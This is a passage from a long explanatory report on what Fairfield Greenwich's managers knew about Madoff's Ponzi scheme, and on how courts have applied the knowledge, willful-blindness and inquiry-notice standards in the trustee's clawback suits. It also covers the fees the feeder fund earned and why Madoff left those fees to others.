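| January 2006 | Tucker to the SEC | Almost certainly the big dealers, such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley | Testimony |
| September 2008 | DiPascali to Fairfield | 20 dealers and banks, mostly European | Internal email |
| March 2009 | Tucker to Massachusetts regulators | He never knew who they were | Testimony |

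Vijayvergiya may have got the two names from Madoff's office in 2005, which would make his answer unverified rather than invented. Tucker was guessing when he answered the SEC, and he made that fairly clear. But the trustee cites an internal message in which someone at the firm conceded that it would not be possible to verify the dealers' identities, and the firm kept telling investors that the dealers were top-tier and well capitalized.

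An email of 24 September 2008 shows that Andrew Smith, a Fairfield executive, wanted Madoff to name the 20 dealers "just for our comfort not to tell the clients". Fairfield could then tell clients that it knew and monitored the dealers. Smith evidently believed that the dealers existed, but knew that the firm could not yet back up what it was telling people. The email is evidence that Fairfield did not know of the fraud but was not honest with its clients.

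By then the firm had been answering the question for more than three years without getting a single confirmed name. The delay is hard to explain as honest trust. Avoidance explains it better than knowledge of the fraud does, since Smith and his colleagues did eventually want the names.

### Rehearsing for the SEC

In December 2005 the SEC asked to interview Vijayvergiya during the investigation that Markopolos's memo had prompted. Before the interview, he and Mark McKeefry, the firm's general counsel, spoke to Madoff by phone. Madoff began, "Obviously this call never took place," and they agreed. He told them that he had been trading for several years under new guidelines, which Fairfield had never received. He said he would send a copy by courier for them to give to the SEC. He also told them repeatedly not to mention options, which he said were no longer part of his model, although Fairfield's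 monthly statements still listed them.

The words come from a record of the call among the trustee's exhibits. It is the worst document for the defense because it shows a risk officer and a lawyer going along with a plan to mislead a regulator. According to Picard, the trustee, they followed the script on 21 December and left out trading anomalies in Fairfield's records. They also did not say that Fairfield had set up its Bermuda company, as Picard alleges, at Madoff's request to avoid US regulators' attention.

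The defendants reply that they told the SEC before and after the call that they were speaking to Madoff, and the trustee objects only that this is incomplete and misleading. The defendants had already given the SEC 11 binders of documents, and Tucker testified under oath the next month. DiPascali later told a court that the account statements Tucker handed over had caused concern at BLMIS, because it was "unhealthy" for the SEC to have two versions of the same document. The defendants add that the SEC's inspector general found contradictions between Fairfield's papers and Madoff's that the SEC should have pursued.

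Vijayvergiya and McKeefry do not seem to have been knowing accomplices. Madoff kept up the pretense of trading during the call, and accomplices would have made sure that their documents matched his. But they did not honestly trust him in the ordinary sense either. They learned that he wanted a regulator to believe something their own statements contradicted, and that he claimed to be trading under rules they had never seen, and honest managers would at least have asked him why.

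### Citco tries to leave

In 2006 Citco insisted that Fairfield disclose the custody arrangement accurately and asked to withdraw as custodian. According to Picard, Fairfield argued that a change would make it harder to attract foreign investors. Fairfield revised the offering document and offered Citco much higher fees, and Citco stayed. Citco's staff told each other that they did little more than retype Madoff's statements.

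The revised document helps the defense a little, because it let a careful reader see who held the assets. Citco's decision to stay also suggests that its senior staff did not expect the assets to be missing, though Meijer worried that they might be. But Fairfield persuaded its worried custodian to stay by paying it more, without giving it the proof it had wanted since 2000. That proof would have cost Fairfield nothing if Madoff had agreed to provide it. The episode is about equally consistent with Fairfield's managers avoiding the truth and with their knowing it.

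Citco's later questions got no further. Tucker had told Citco's staff not to upset Madoff, and Lipton handled their written questions for Madoff. On 29 February 2008 Citco asked Lipton for help with its annual checks on BLMIS. He replied the same day that Fairfield was forwarding the request. Citco followed up more than ten times, sending its last reminder on 8 December, three days before Madoff's arrest.

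The trustee calls the delay a deliberate effort to stop Citco from discovering the fraud. The emails establish the delay but not its purpose, which he infers. Fairfield may have forwarded the questions and then been unwilling to press Madoff for answers. Either way, someone at Fairfield knew for nine months that the custodian's basic questions had gone unanswered.

### "Are all funds there?"

On 13 June 2008 Berman sent Vijayvergiya his report on the May statements. His reports had been summaries for 13 years, but this one included commentary. He pointed out several transactions that did not match the usual pairing of shares and options, and wrote that they had produced "excess profits". He could not easily explain them and encouraged Fairfield to investigate.

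The two men then spoke. Handwritten notes in the trustee's exhibits list Berman's suggestions that Fairfield get an email confirmation of each options trade on the day it happened, learn who the dealers were and assess the danger of a market in which nobody would trade. The notes also include the words "conduct asset audit—are all funds there?"

The trustee says that Fairfield did none of this and hid Berman's concerns. He overstates the point a little, because in September the firm sent Madoff more than 40 questions, including some about the dealers and about keeping clients' assets separate. Still, there is no sign that anyone carried out the audit, and Berman's question called for an outside check because Madoff's own word was in doubt.

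By the end of this conversation, the possibility that money was missing had occurred to Vijayvergiya. His notes do not show that he believed it, and he would have had no need to write the question down if he already knew the answer. His conduct over the next three months is consistent with avoidance, because he had specific advice from his own reviewer and did not take the one step that could have settled the matter.

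### The last autumn and the managers' own money

In September 2008, during the financial crisis, Fairfield's staff worried about how Madoff could find enough options. On 2 October Noel, Tucker and McKeefry met Madoff and DiPascali at their office, and Vijayvergiya joined by phone. Vijayvergiya wrote the next day that the pair had been as informative as he had seen them in six years. Piedrahita, a partner and Noel's son-in-law, had already told all the staff that Madoff had once again performed in the most trying circumstances in a century. On 3 November another employee reported that BLMIS had its "buying hats on".

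These messages are consistent with honest trust in Madoff, though some were pep talks. They rule out knowledge of the fraud only for writers who were sincere, and the trustee disputes that any of them were.

The defense's most persuasive argument is that the managers also had their own money with Madoff. According to the defendants' figures in Picard, Noel and his family had at least $15 million in two Fairfield funds by December 2008, including about $5 million added late that year. Tucker and his wife had put $9 million into the Emerald funds, which Madoff had encouraged Fairfield to launch that autumn and which supposedly ran a version of the strategy with borrowed money. Andrés and Corina Piedrahita had more than $10 million invested. Vijayvergiya had over 40% of his net worth and his whole pension with Madoff. Funkhouser, the defendants' expert, wrote that it would be irrational for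 people who knew of a Ponzi scheme to invest in it.

The trustee replies that the defendants offer no independent proof of the amounts and that some of the money may have come from earlier withdrawals from Madoff. He also contrasts the losses with the $800 million or more in fees that Fairfield earned from Sentry. Hirsch adds that clients expect hedge-fund managers to invest alongside them, so even managers who knew would have had to invest.

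The Noels', Tuckers' and Piedrahitas' stakes totaled about $34 million, or 4% of those fees. The comparison makes the trustee's case look somewhat stronger than it is, because the firm had expenses and other partners to pay. Even so, a dishonest manager might accept a loss of that size to keep clients.

The money that went in at the end is harder to explain that way. The trustee suggests that the managers were trying to prop up the scheme, but Madoff's clients were asking for about $7 billion, and the roughly $14 million that Noel's family and the Tuckers added could not have saved it. The founders' names might have helped to sell the new fund, but if they had known that the scheme was about to collapse, they would have expected to lose their money. The trustee accepts that Noel and Tucker invested in Emerald. If the amounts are right and the money was theirs, the late investments are strong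 evidence that neither of them knew there were no trades. The two men could still have avoided finding out, because people can invest in something they have chosen not to examine.

In December 2008 Vijayvergiya tried to sell the Sentry shares in his pension, and the trustee lists this among the signs that he knew. The trustee also says that Sentry was the only investment available to the Bermuda employees' pension plan, so the pension is poor evidence of confidence in Madoff. That is fair, but the trustee does not explain in the filing where Vijayvergiya could have moved the money.

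If he had known for years, he would probably have tried to get out before the last days of the scheme. As a risk officer, he also had good reason not to keep his whole pension in one fund. His attempt to sell is consistent with his becoming afraid late, possibly after Berman's question. It weakens any claim that he still trusted Madoff completely, but it does not show what he knew in earlier years.

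### After the arrest

Some of the accusations that followed were weaker than they sounded. In February 2009 Markopolos told Congress that Greenwich Sentry, a Fairfield fund for US investors, had used three auditors in three years and might have been shopping for a lenient one. InvestmentNews' *Whistleblower faults Madoff feeder fund* (2009) reported the reply from Fairfield's spokesman that one of the changes was from PwC's Dutch affiliate to its Toronto office. The other was from a smaller firm to PwC, which a fund seeking an easy audit would be unlikely to do. Markopolos also said that one of his colleagues had questioned Vijayvergiya about risk for 45 minutes without getting satisfactory answers.

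That spring, William Galvin, the top securities regulator in Massachusetts, filed a civil fraud complaint alleging that Fairfield had misled investors about its checks on Madoff. According to *Madoff feeder fund accused of fraud and deception*, an article in Risk.net, Galvin said the managers were "blinded by fees" and had ignored anything that might burst "their lucrative bubble". Fairfield called this hindsight and argued that if Madoff had fooled the SEC and thousands of investors, there was no reason to think Fairfield could have done better.

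That reply overlooks that Fairfield, unlike the others, received the trade records every month, had direct access to Madoff, and charged clients for using both. But in his complaint, Galvin accused the firm of avoidance and deception, not of knowing about the Ponzi scheme. The defendants point this out, and the trustee calls it immaterial without denying it. Two Fairfield companies settled in September 2009 without admitting wrongdoing.

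Funkhouser's report for the defendants makes the fullest case that Fairfield's managers honestly trusted Madoff. He used to investigate brokers for FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. He argues that people in on a fraud would not have hired reviewers, bought risk software and kept asking questions. Fairfield could also point to the SEC, which had investigated Madoff and told Fairfield that it was not recommending action against the firm. And Madoff had paid Sentry about $3.2 billion on request, out of the $4.25 billion the fund had deposited since 1990.

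Hirsch and the trustee answer each point. Fairfield needed more monitoring to compete for institutional investors, who were demanding it, and the software analyzed statements that came from Madoff. SEC staff wrote in their closing memo that they had found no evidence of fraud, but Fairfield's managers did not see the memo until after the arrest. Hirsch adds that Fairfield met some clients' withdrawals from cash it already held, so those withdrawals did not test BLMIS. These answers show that the evidence was weaker than it looked, but it may still have reassured the managers.

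The most important testimony supporting the managers' defense came from DiPascali, who was cooperating with prosecutors when he testified in 2013. He said Madoff worried about the hedge funds because they were professionals with time to study the paperwork, so the fake records had to be good. BLMIS classed Tucker as a "pro" who required more detailed fabrications. When a defense lawyer asked DiPascali whether he and Madoff had for years "outfoxed even the smartest attorneys at Fairfield Greenwich", DiPascali said yes.

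The trustee rightly objects that DiPascali could not know what was in Tucker's mind, and DiPascali's "yes" answered a leading question. But DiPascali was well placed to know whether Madoff treated Fairfield as a partner in the fraud, and as a cooperating witness he had a strong incentive to name more accomplices. The SEC also investigated Fairfield after the collapse and has never brought a case against the defendants. Hirsch says this means only that nobody charged them, but together with DiPascali's testimony it makes an agreement between Madoff and Fairfield's managers unlikely. His testimony does not rule out that the managers suspected the truth on their own and said nothing, since that would have left him with the same impression.

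## How have courts decided what the funds' managers knew?

Courts have not yet decided what Fairfield's managers knew, and most of the other feeder funds settled before a judge or jury could rule on theirs. Judges have put much more work into the preliminary question of how sure a manager must have been before he has to give money back. A manager who should have checked can owe a very different sum from one who knew there were no trades. These are civil suits, so the side with the burden of proof has to show only that its account is more likely than not.

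### Three standards, one manager

Suppose Weber runs a small feeder fund. In 2006 his analyst shows him that the options on Madoff's statements outnumber all those traded on the exchange. Weber concludes that Madoff is probably not trading, although he could be trading the options with private dealers. The analyst offers to phone one of those dealers. Weber forbids the call and tells the analyst to stop comparing the statements with the exchange's figures.

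In 2014 Stuart Bernstein, a bankruptcy judge who handled many of the Madoff suits, described actual knowledge as a high level of certainty about a fact, without any substantial doubt. Weber does not have actual knowledge, because he still thinks the trades might be real. A court can infer actual knowledge from circumstantial evidence even if the person denies it.

The leading definition of willful blindness comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A Hong Kong company had copied a fryer made by the French firm SEB. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not tell the lawyer that the design was a copy. The US Supreme Court held that a person is willfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness,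 which means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, which means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. Weber is willfully blind under this definition because he thought the fraud probable and stopped the phone call.

Inquiry notice depends less on what Weber believed than on the facts he knew. A court asks whether those facts would have led a reasonable person in his position to look into possible fraud, and whether a diligent inquiry would have uncovered it. Weber knew about the option volumes. A reasonable fund manager would have followed them up with dealers, and any dealer who had never sold Madoff an option would have said so.

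If Weber read the same figures but instead decided that Madoff was front-running, and never got around to making a call, he would no longer be willfully blind, because he would not think it highly probable that the trades were fake. He would still be on inquiry notice. His lawyers could argue that an inquiry would have failed, as the SEC's did, but a diligent one would include the call to an outsider that the SEC's staff never made.

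### Why the standard decides the money

A bankruptcy trustee must first avoid, or cancel, the payment that left the bankrupt firm, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2022) explained in a Madoff case. The trustee can then recover the money from whoever received it, including later recipients. In a feeder case, BLMIS paid the fund, which then paid fees to its managers or paid investors who sold their shares.

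Because Madoff made his payments to keep a fraud going, section 548(a)(1)(A) of the Bankruptcy Code lets the trustee cancel those made in the two years before the bankruptcy. New York law lets him go back six years. Against the federal claim, a customer who acted in good faith can keep payments up to the value he gave. That value includes deposits but not invented profits, so an honest customer keeps his principal and has to return two years of profits.

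Section 546(e) of the code, known as the securities safe harbor, removes most of the older claims. It protects payments that settle securities trades or are connected with securities contracts, when they go to or from brokers, banks and similar firms. According to the district court, Congress enacted the first version in 1978 after a judge let a trustee pursue $12 million in margin payments. Markets would be fragile if one broker's failure could reopen years of finished trades. The safe harbor does not bar the two-year federal fraud claim. In 2014 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the safe harbor covered Madoff's payments even though he had bought no securities, partly because his customers had signed agreements for him to trade.

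But a recipient who knew about the fraud can lose this protection, as Jed Rakoff, a federal district judge in Manhattan, ruled in April 2013. He reasoned that someone who knew there were no trades also knew that a payment from Madoff was not settling a trade.

Suppose Weber's fund withdrew $60 million of its own deposits from BLMIS in the last six years, including $20 million in the last two. The final two columns use the rules on good faith that courts applied after 2014 and after 2021.

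| What Weber believed and did | Strictest standard he meets | Fund repays, 2014 rule | Fund repays, 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from a BLMIS employee that there were no trades | Actual knowledge | $60 million | $60 million |
| Thought there were probably no trades and forbade the call | Willful blindness | $20 million | $20 million |
| Suspected front-running and never called | Inquiry notice | Nothing | $20 million |
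| Never saw the option volumes or any other warning | None | Nothing | Nothing |

The trustee disputes the second row. He argues that willful blindness is a form of knowledge, which would put all $60 million at risk.

### Judge Rakoff narrows the suits

The bankruptcy court at first sided with the trustee. Between 2009 and 2011 several defendants asked it to dismiss his complaints, arguing that he had not shown they acted in bad faith. Judge Burton Lifland refused because he held that defendants had to prove their good faith at trial. Hundreds of defendants then asked the district court to take over the legal questions. According to Picard, their motions affected 807 proceedings.

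In 2014 Rakoff changed the standard for good faith, holding that a customer of a failed broker lacked it only if he had actual knowledge of the fraud or was willfully blind to it. He also shifted the burden to the trustee, who had to allege specific facts showing this at the outset. He reasoned that an investor has no inherent duty to inquire about his own stockbroker, so penalizing him for failing to investigate would be "unfair and unworkable." He thought that requiring defendants to plead good faith would undercut the law's aims of stable markets and confident investors.

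Rakoff's reasoning is persuasive for a retired dentist with a brokerage account, who picks a regulated firm and reads the statements. The law on brokers exists partly so that he doesn't have to investigate further. The same rule covered feeder funds, but the reasoning is much less persuasive for them because they charged their clients for checking on Madoff.

It also put the trustee at a disadvantage, since the best evidence of what a bank's employees believed was in the bank's own files. In 2018 the bankruptcy court refused to let him gather limited evidence on good faith before rewriting his complaints. Bernstein then rejected new complaints against Citibank, Fortis and RBS because they did not allege enough to show willful blindness.

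### The Second Circuit restores inquiry notice

In October 2019, Judge Bernstein of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York ruled that the trustee's allegations against Citibank did not amount to willful blindness. The court's *Memorandum Decision Denying Trustees Motion* (2019) sets out those allegations. The trustee alleged that Citibank did its checks on Madoff mainly through an affiliate that specialized in derivatives, including the exchange-listed S&P 100 options Madoff was supposedly trading. He also alleged that in April 2005 another company in the group entered into a swap, a contract to exchange payments, as part of a deal linked to Fairfield.

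The trustee appealed this ruling and a similar one in favor of the investment fund Legacy Capital. On 30 August 2021 the Second Circuit overturned both. It held in *Picard v. Citibank* that inquiry notice is the test for whether a recipient acted in good faith, and that the trustee does not have to plead a lack of good faith. Courts had given "good faith" this meaning in bankruptcy law for generations, and the judges found nothing in the law on failed brokers that required a different one.

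The decision also answers Rakoff's worry about investors' duties. Under inquiry notice, investors do not have to monitor their brokers. They lose the good-faith defense only if they already know facts that would make a reasonable person in their position look further. Because the standard depends on the investor's position, a court can expect more of an options desk than of a dentist. The dentist would still have to plead and prove good faith, however, and might pay a lawyer to do it.

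The Supreme Court declined to hear Citibank's appeal in February 2022. That May, a federal judge allowed the trustee, Irving Picard, to renew a $265 million claim against other financial institutions because of the Second Circuit's ruling, according to Law360's case page *In Re* (2020). But the Second Circuit had not found that Citibank was on inquiry notice. It had sent the Citibank suit back to the lower court, and Picard listed the suit among his active cases in April 2026.

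### Katz and Wilpon

Rakoff first applied his approach in the trustee's case against Fred Wilpon and Saul Katz, the owners of the New York Mets baseball team. The two brothers-in-law ran a property business called Sterling Equities and held hundreds of accounts with Madoff through family and partners. They were his direct customers, not feeder managers. The trustee sought more than $1 billion from them and their associates, according to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service.

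The trustee relied heavily on the advice available to the partners. Katz had helped found a hedge-fund firm, Sterling Stamos, whose staff evaluated other managers. Its former chief investment officer, Noreen Harrington, testified that she had told Katz that Madoff's returns were either front-running or fiction. The trustee also emphasized that the partners had looked into insurance against fraud. But Peter Stamos, who ran the firm, testified that he had told Katz he assumed Madoff was honest.

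Harrington's warning would be strong evidence under inquiry notice, because a reasonable investor who heard it from his own chief investment officer would have looked into it. Under willful blindness it matters only if Katz believed her, and he also had Stamos's contrary opinion. The insurance is weak evidence under either standard, because people insure against losses they don't expect.

In September 2011 Rakoff applied the safe harbor and threw out nearly all the claims that reached back more than two years. The partners would have to return two years of profits whatever they had believed, but they could keep their principal unless they had been willfully blind. In the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the partners' lawyers at Davis Polk asked him to rule for their clients without a trial. The trustee opposed this in the *Trustee's Memorandum of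 Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. In March 2012 Rakoff held that the partners owed up to $83.3 million in profits. He left a jury to decide whether they also owed $303 million of principal, but wrote that he doubted the trustee could show bad faith.

The two sides settled on 19 March 2012, the day the trial was due to start. The partners agreed to pay $162 million, and the trustee dropped the accusation of willful blindness. The partners had claims of about $178 million for accounts that had lost money, and whatever they received on those would go toward the settlement, so they might pay little or nothing themselves. Under the Second Circuit's later rule, they would have been much more likely to lose the $303 million.

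### Merkin and Ascot

J. Ezra Merkin ran the Ascot funds. Victor Teicher, a money manager who had worked with him, testified that he had told Merkin that returns as consistent as Madoff's did not seem possible. According to Midpage, the trustee alleged that BLMIS made 11 payments totaling $494.6 million to Merkin's funds over six years.

Merkin's case is the clearest example of a court separating willful blindness from actual knowledge. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York ruled that the trustee's allegations, if true, would show that Merkin was willfully blind to the fictitious trading, but not that he actually knew of it. The court dismissed the claims that required actual knowledge, which removed the older payments from the case and left the two-year federal claim.

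Bernstein refused in January 2017 to decide that claim without a trial. He thought a factfinder could reasonably conclude either that Merkin had avoided the truth or that he had not. The parties settled for $280 million in 2018, before the question was decided. Merkin had agreed in 2012 to pay $410 million to end a suit by the New York attorney general, who accused him of misleading his investors about who was managing their money. That suit did not depend on whether he knew about the Ponzi scheme.

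### When investors sued the managers

Clients of the feeder funds could also sue the managers for securities fraud, under a different test. A complaint must allege facts that strongly suggest the managers intended to deceive or were extremely reckless, and that explanation must be at least as convincing as any innocent one. Judges apply this test before the plaintiff has seen the defendants' documents.

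In *Saltz v. First Frontier* (2010), an investor in a fund that had placed its money with Madoff failed that test. The complaint listed familiar red flags, such as the steady returns and the tiny auditor. The judge thought it more likely that Madoff had fooled the fund's managers, as he had fooled the regulators, and dismissed the case. The Second Circuit agreed in 2012. The decision is a sensible answer to the argument that the managers must have known because the red flags look obvious today. But the outcome depended on how little the investor could allege, and nobody examined the managers' emails or questioned them under oath.

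Fairfield's investors got further when their class action, *Anwar v. Fairfield Greenwich*, survived a similar motion in August 2010. They could point to Fairfield's detailed promises about its own checks on Madoff, and to facts suggesting it had not carried them out. A manager who believes in Madoff can still be reckless about whether such a promise is true.

Fairfield's side settled with the class for $50.25 million in 2013. Three service providers also paid: Citco $125 million, PwC $55 million and GlobeOp, another administrator, $5 million. The Madoff trustee, who in one filing called Fairfield one of Madoff's largest marketing and investor relations arms, tried to stop the Fairfield settlement because he was pursuing the same people for the same money. The Second Circuit ruled against him in 2014. In 2025 he and the remaining defendants agreed to allow sworn evidence from 71 witnesses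 in the class action and two regulators' investigations in his own suits.

### The trustee's case against Fairfield

Picard sued the Fairfield funds in May 2009 for about $3.5 billion and added the managers in 2010. Liquidators, officials who wind up a failed company, controlled the funds by then, and they settled in 2011. A court entered a judgment of $3.054 billion against Sentry, and the liquidators agreed to pay $70 million. They also transferred the funds' own claims against the managers to Picard. In 2019 he settled with 12 people from the firm, among them Daniel Lipton, Mark McKeefry and Andrew Smith. Walter Noel died in December 2023, and his estate replaced him as a defendant alongside Jeffrey Tucker, Andrés Piedrahita, Amit Vijayvergiya and others.

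In August 2021 a bankruptcy judge, who had to assume that Picard's allegations were true, refused to dismiss the case except for the claims against Corina Piedrahita as an individual. The defendants then wanted a ruling on actual knowledge as soon as the witnesses had testified. Judge Lisa Beckerman did not immediately allow it, and the two sides eventually agreed to exchange expert reports first. The defendants filed their motion for partial summary judgment on 5 December 2025.

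A judge can decide a point without a trial only if no reasonable factfinder could decide for the other side, and she must read the disputed evidence in that side's favor. The defendants argue that they did not know BLMIS was not trading, so the safe harbor protects every payment more than two years old. In his opposition of 26 January 2026, Picard replies that they did know, and that state of mind is a question for trial.

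Much depends on how the judge defines knowledge. Picard argues that conscious avoidance and willful blindness both satisfy the requirement. He cites the Supreme Court's opinion in *Global-Tech*, which helps him because it treats a willfully blind person as nearly equivalent to one who knows. But the Supreme Court was interpreting patent law, while Rakoff's 2013 exception assumes that the recipient knew the payments were not settling trades. A manager who strongly suspected this would not quite have known it. The bankruptcy court's treatment of Merkin also counts against Picard, although a judge of the same court does not have to follow it.

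Fairfield's files are stronger evidence that the defendants avoided learning of the fraud than that they knew of it, so the motion could depend on whether avoidance is legally enough. If it is, the defendants will find it hard to escape a trial over all six years. Otherwise, Picard must persuade a factfinder that people who gossiped about Madoff's next trade knew he was not trading.

Picard wants the judge to disregard the conclusions of Funkhouser, the defendants' expert, about the defendants' state of mind, arguing that an expert cannot testify to what someone else was thinking. The objection is sound, but Picard's own brief relies on expert opinions to show that the defendants knew. Experts can properly explain which documents would have alarmed a competent manager, but the judge or jury that hears the witnesses must decide whether these managers were alarmed.

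Beckerman heard argument on the motion on 25 March 2026, but the docket entries that the Madoff Trustee published for 21 July to 17 August include no ruling. Even if the defendants win, Picard could still pursue payments from the last two years, for which inquiry notice is enough to defeat good faith. He also has a companion suit, based on claims he took over from the liquidators, in which he accuses two of the Fairfield companies of breaching their contracts with the funds, which a company can do without suspecting the manager it agreed to monitor.

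The outcome also matters to the banks and investors that Picard is suing over Madoff money they received through Sentry. To recover the older payments they received, he must first cancel the payments from BLMIS to Sentry, and he can do that only if Sentry, through the people who ran it, knew about the fraud. This helps to explain why defendants in the suits against Barclays and Lombard Odier, a Swiss bank, arranged to question former Fairfield employees.

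### The liquidators' separate suits

News reports about "the Fairfield case" often concern suits that the funds' liquidators, not Picard, filed in the United States. The defendants are investors who sold their Sentry shares before the collapse, not the fund's managers. The liquidators argued that the sale prices were too high because the fund's assets did not exist. The law firm Nelson Mullins puts the total at about $6 billion.

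On 5 August 2025 the Second Circuit held that the safe harbor blocked the suits. The panel ruled even for investors who, the liquidators alleged, "knew or had reason to know" about the inflated prices, according to Octus, a financial news service. Octus also reports that the panel said Citco suspected the fraud but did not know of it. Unlike Picard, the liquidators had no two-year federal fraud claim as an alternative.

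The Second Circuit declined in October 2025 to revisit the ruling, which affected about 300 suits (Cameron, 2025, *Under The Radar*). The liquidators then petitioned the Supreme Court. The justices were due to consider the petition on 28 September 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *No. 25-1089*, 2026) and turned it down on 5 October, according to Law360's *High Court Won't Hear Madoff Feeder Funds' Clawback Appeal*.

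Neither court decided whether the investors knew about the fraud, and Picard can still use the two-year claim against them despite the rulings. Citibank, whose Swiss affiliate was among the winners in the liquidators' litigation, is still a defendant in Picard's.

### What a judgment or a settlement proves

None of the suits described here has produced a verdict on what a manager knew. At each stage of a lawsuit, the court decides a narrower question than a headline may suggest.

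| Outcome | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge refuses to dismiss | Fairfield, 2021 | The allegations would be enough if they were true |
| Judge dismisses | First Frontier, 2010 | The complaint did not make guilt likely enough |
| Judge sends the case to trial | Merkin, 2017 | A reasonable factfinder could decide either way |
| Both sides agree to a judgment | Sentry, 2011 | The fund's liquidators accepted the terms |
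| Defendant does not oppose a judgment | Square One, 2025 | Nobody contested the trustee's evidence |
| Settlement | Katz and Wilpon, 2012 | Both sides preferred it to a trial |

Liquidators who had no part in running Sentry agreed to the judgment against it, so the judgment is not a finding of guilt. The fund was insolvent, so they gave up little by accepting a $3.054 billion judgment, of which they paid a small fraction. In return, they kept a claim of $230 million against Madoff's estate, down from about $960 million, and a share of whatever Picard recovers from the managers.

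Settling also costs funds that had accounts at BLMIS less than the amount they pay. A fund that returns $100 million gains a claim for the same amount. Larger claimants have so far received 73% of their claims, so the real cost is close to $27 million, plus the delay. In the suit over HSBC's role, one feeder, Thema International, paid about $687 million in 2017, and several others reached settlements worth hundreds of millions. HSBC, which would not gain such a claim by settling, is still contesting the suit. A fund's willingness to pay reflects this arithmetic more than its managers' beliefs.

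Defendants who received the money second-hand get no such claim, and their settlements are usually a smaller share of what the trustee wanted. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a state investment fund that had money in Sentry, settled in 2026 for $75.5 million, about 25% of the $300 million claimed. That percentage doesn't measure the chance that the authority was at fault. A court had already dismissed $100 million of the claim, which the trustee was trying to restore, and nobody outside the negotiations knows how the parties weighed that dispute, the legal bills or the authority's other defenses.

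Settlement amounts are most informative about what defendants knew when bad faith would make them owe much more and they have the means to pay. Merkin's funds paid $280 million when the trustee could recover principal only by proving willful blindness, so both sides probably took the accusation seriously. Katz and Wilpon's $162 million settlement is weaker evidence, because they already owed up to $83.3 million regardless of what they had believed and the trustee withdrew the accusation.

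Even a verdict against Fairfield might not establish what any one person believed. The law often imputes knowledge, treating what a partner or employee knew as known to the firm. Picard argues that this applies among the defendants. Suppose one partner doubts that Madoff's options exist, another has learned that Madoff's auditor has a single employee, and a third hears that Citco cannot get its questions answered. A court could attribute all three to the firm and find it on inquiry notice, although nobody there had put them together.

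## What would asking have cost?

The courts have concentrated on what Fairfield's managers knew, but the managers' incentives are easier to measure because Fairfield kept records of what it earned from Sentry. A partner who pressed Madoff for proof risked the firm's largest source of income, because the fees would stop if Madoff was a fraud, and he might return the money if he was honest but secretive. Fairfield's clients had less income to lose by asking and much more of their own money to lose by keeping quiet, yet most of them left it to Fairfield to ask questions.

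### What Fairfield earned from Sentry

Picard (2020), in *Second Amended Complaint*, puts the managers' fee in Sentry's early years at 20% of the fund's gains. In a December 2005 letter to the SEC, Fairfield Greenwich Advisors (2005), one of the group's companies, wrote that Sentry's manager received 1% of the fund's assets each year, paid monthly, as well as 20% of any new gain each quarter. The agreement dated from July 2003, and Fairfield had restated it on 1 October 2004, but the company did not mention when the 1% fee began.

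Fairfield's 1% fee on $7 billion is $70 million a year. If Madoff reported a gain of 10%, or $700 million, Fairfield's 20% share of the gain is another $140 million. The total is $210 million a year, or about $196 million if Fairfield subtracted the 1% before calculating the gain. Of the 10 percentage points, clients kept about 7 and paid the rest in fees. Sentry had to pay these fees in real money, although the gains were invented.

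The amounts in Fairfield's own records, which Hirsch collected, are lower.

| Year | Sentry's assets at year-end | Net revenue from Sentry | Share of Fairfield's net revenue | Revenue as a share of Sentry's assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $4.6 billion | $60.3 million | 80% | 1.3% |
| 2004 | $5.3 billion | $70.7 million | 65% | 1.3% |
| 2005 | $5.0 billion | $84.0 million | 59% | 1.7% |
| 2006 | $5.8 billion | $136.7 million | 68% | 2.4% |
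| 2007 | $7.1 billion | $141.9 million | 61% | 2.0% |

Fairfield earned more on each dollar after 2004, which would make sense if the 1% fee began with the restated agreement. The figures fall short of $210 million partly because Madoff was reporting gains of less than 10% by then. They are also net of some costs, probably including payments to the agents who sold the fund. Hirsch counts at least $800 million in fees from 2002 to the middle of 2008. After Sentry went into liquidation, it demanded that the managers return $919 million in management fees, according to Courthouse News.

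Much of this money went to a few people. The Royal Gazette's *Fairfield Greenwich (Bda) faces state complaint over Madoff relationship* describes a pay worksheet that Massachusetts regulators obtained. It appeared to show that Andrés Piedrahita earned more than $45 million in 2007, and that Jeffrey Tucker and Walter Noel earned more than $30 million. Tucker had testified that Madoff's accounts brought him about $100 million over ten years.

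Other feeders earned less but still had large fees to lose. Merkin's Ascot Partners charged a management fee of 1.5%, according to Institutional Investor, which comes to $27 million a year on $1.8 billion. PLANADVISER's *Madoff Trustee Goes After Tremont for $2.1B* reports the trustee's allegation that Tremont earned as much as $240 million in fees tied to Madoff, more than $180 million of it in the last six years. Tremont replied that it had "acted capably and appropriately".

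### Why Madoff left the fees to others

Madoff charged Fairfield's accounts 4 cents a share and $1 for each option contract. Hirsch estimates that these commissions came to $416 million between 1996 and 2008. If Madoff had instead charged a fee of 1% of assets plus 20% of gains, he would have received $1.46 billion from the same accounts. He gave up $132 million in 2007 by charging only commissions.

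A client of a fund of hedge funds normally pays two sets of fees. Suppose a manager gains 10% and charges 1% of assets and 20% of the gain, which leaves 7%. If the fund of funds charges the same rates, it takes 1% plus a fifth of the remaining 7%, and the client keeps 4.6%. Madoff charged neither fee, so a feeder could charge both and the client still kept 7%. This made Madoff easy to sell. Ted Seides of the investment firm Protégé Partners told Institutional Investor that the feeders' business had "everything to do with maximizing their own profits".

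The same generosity was a warning, because a manager with Madoff's record could have charged the full fee and still turned clients away. In 45 years in the business, Hirsch had never met a manager who would give up so much. Madoff's stated wish to avoid marketing explains why he used feeders, but he could still have asked them for half the fees.

A Ponzi operator has a simple reason not to ask for a fee. A fee moves money from a client's account to the manager's, and Madoff already controlled the account that held his clients' cash. Charging clients more would have brought in no new money and made it harder to attract the deposits he needed.

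Madoff's commissions also made him look less like an investment adviser. In the 2005 letter, Fairfield Greenwich Advisors argued that BLMIS did not have "investment discretion" over the funds, partly because it received only commissions, even though it chose when to trade and at what price. This argument supported Madoff's claim to be only a broker, which kept him off the SEC's register of advisers until 2006.

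### What happened to people who asked

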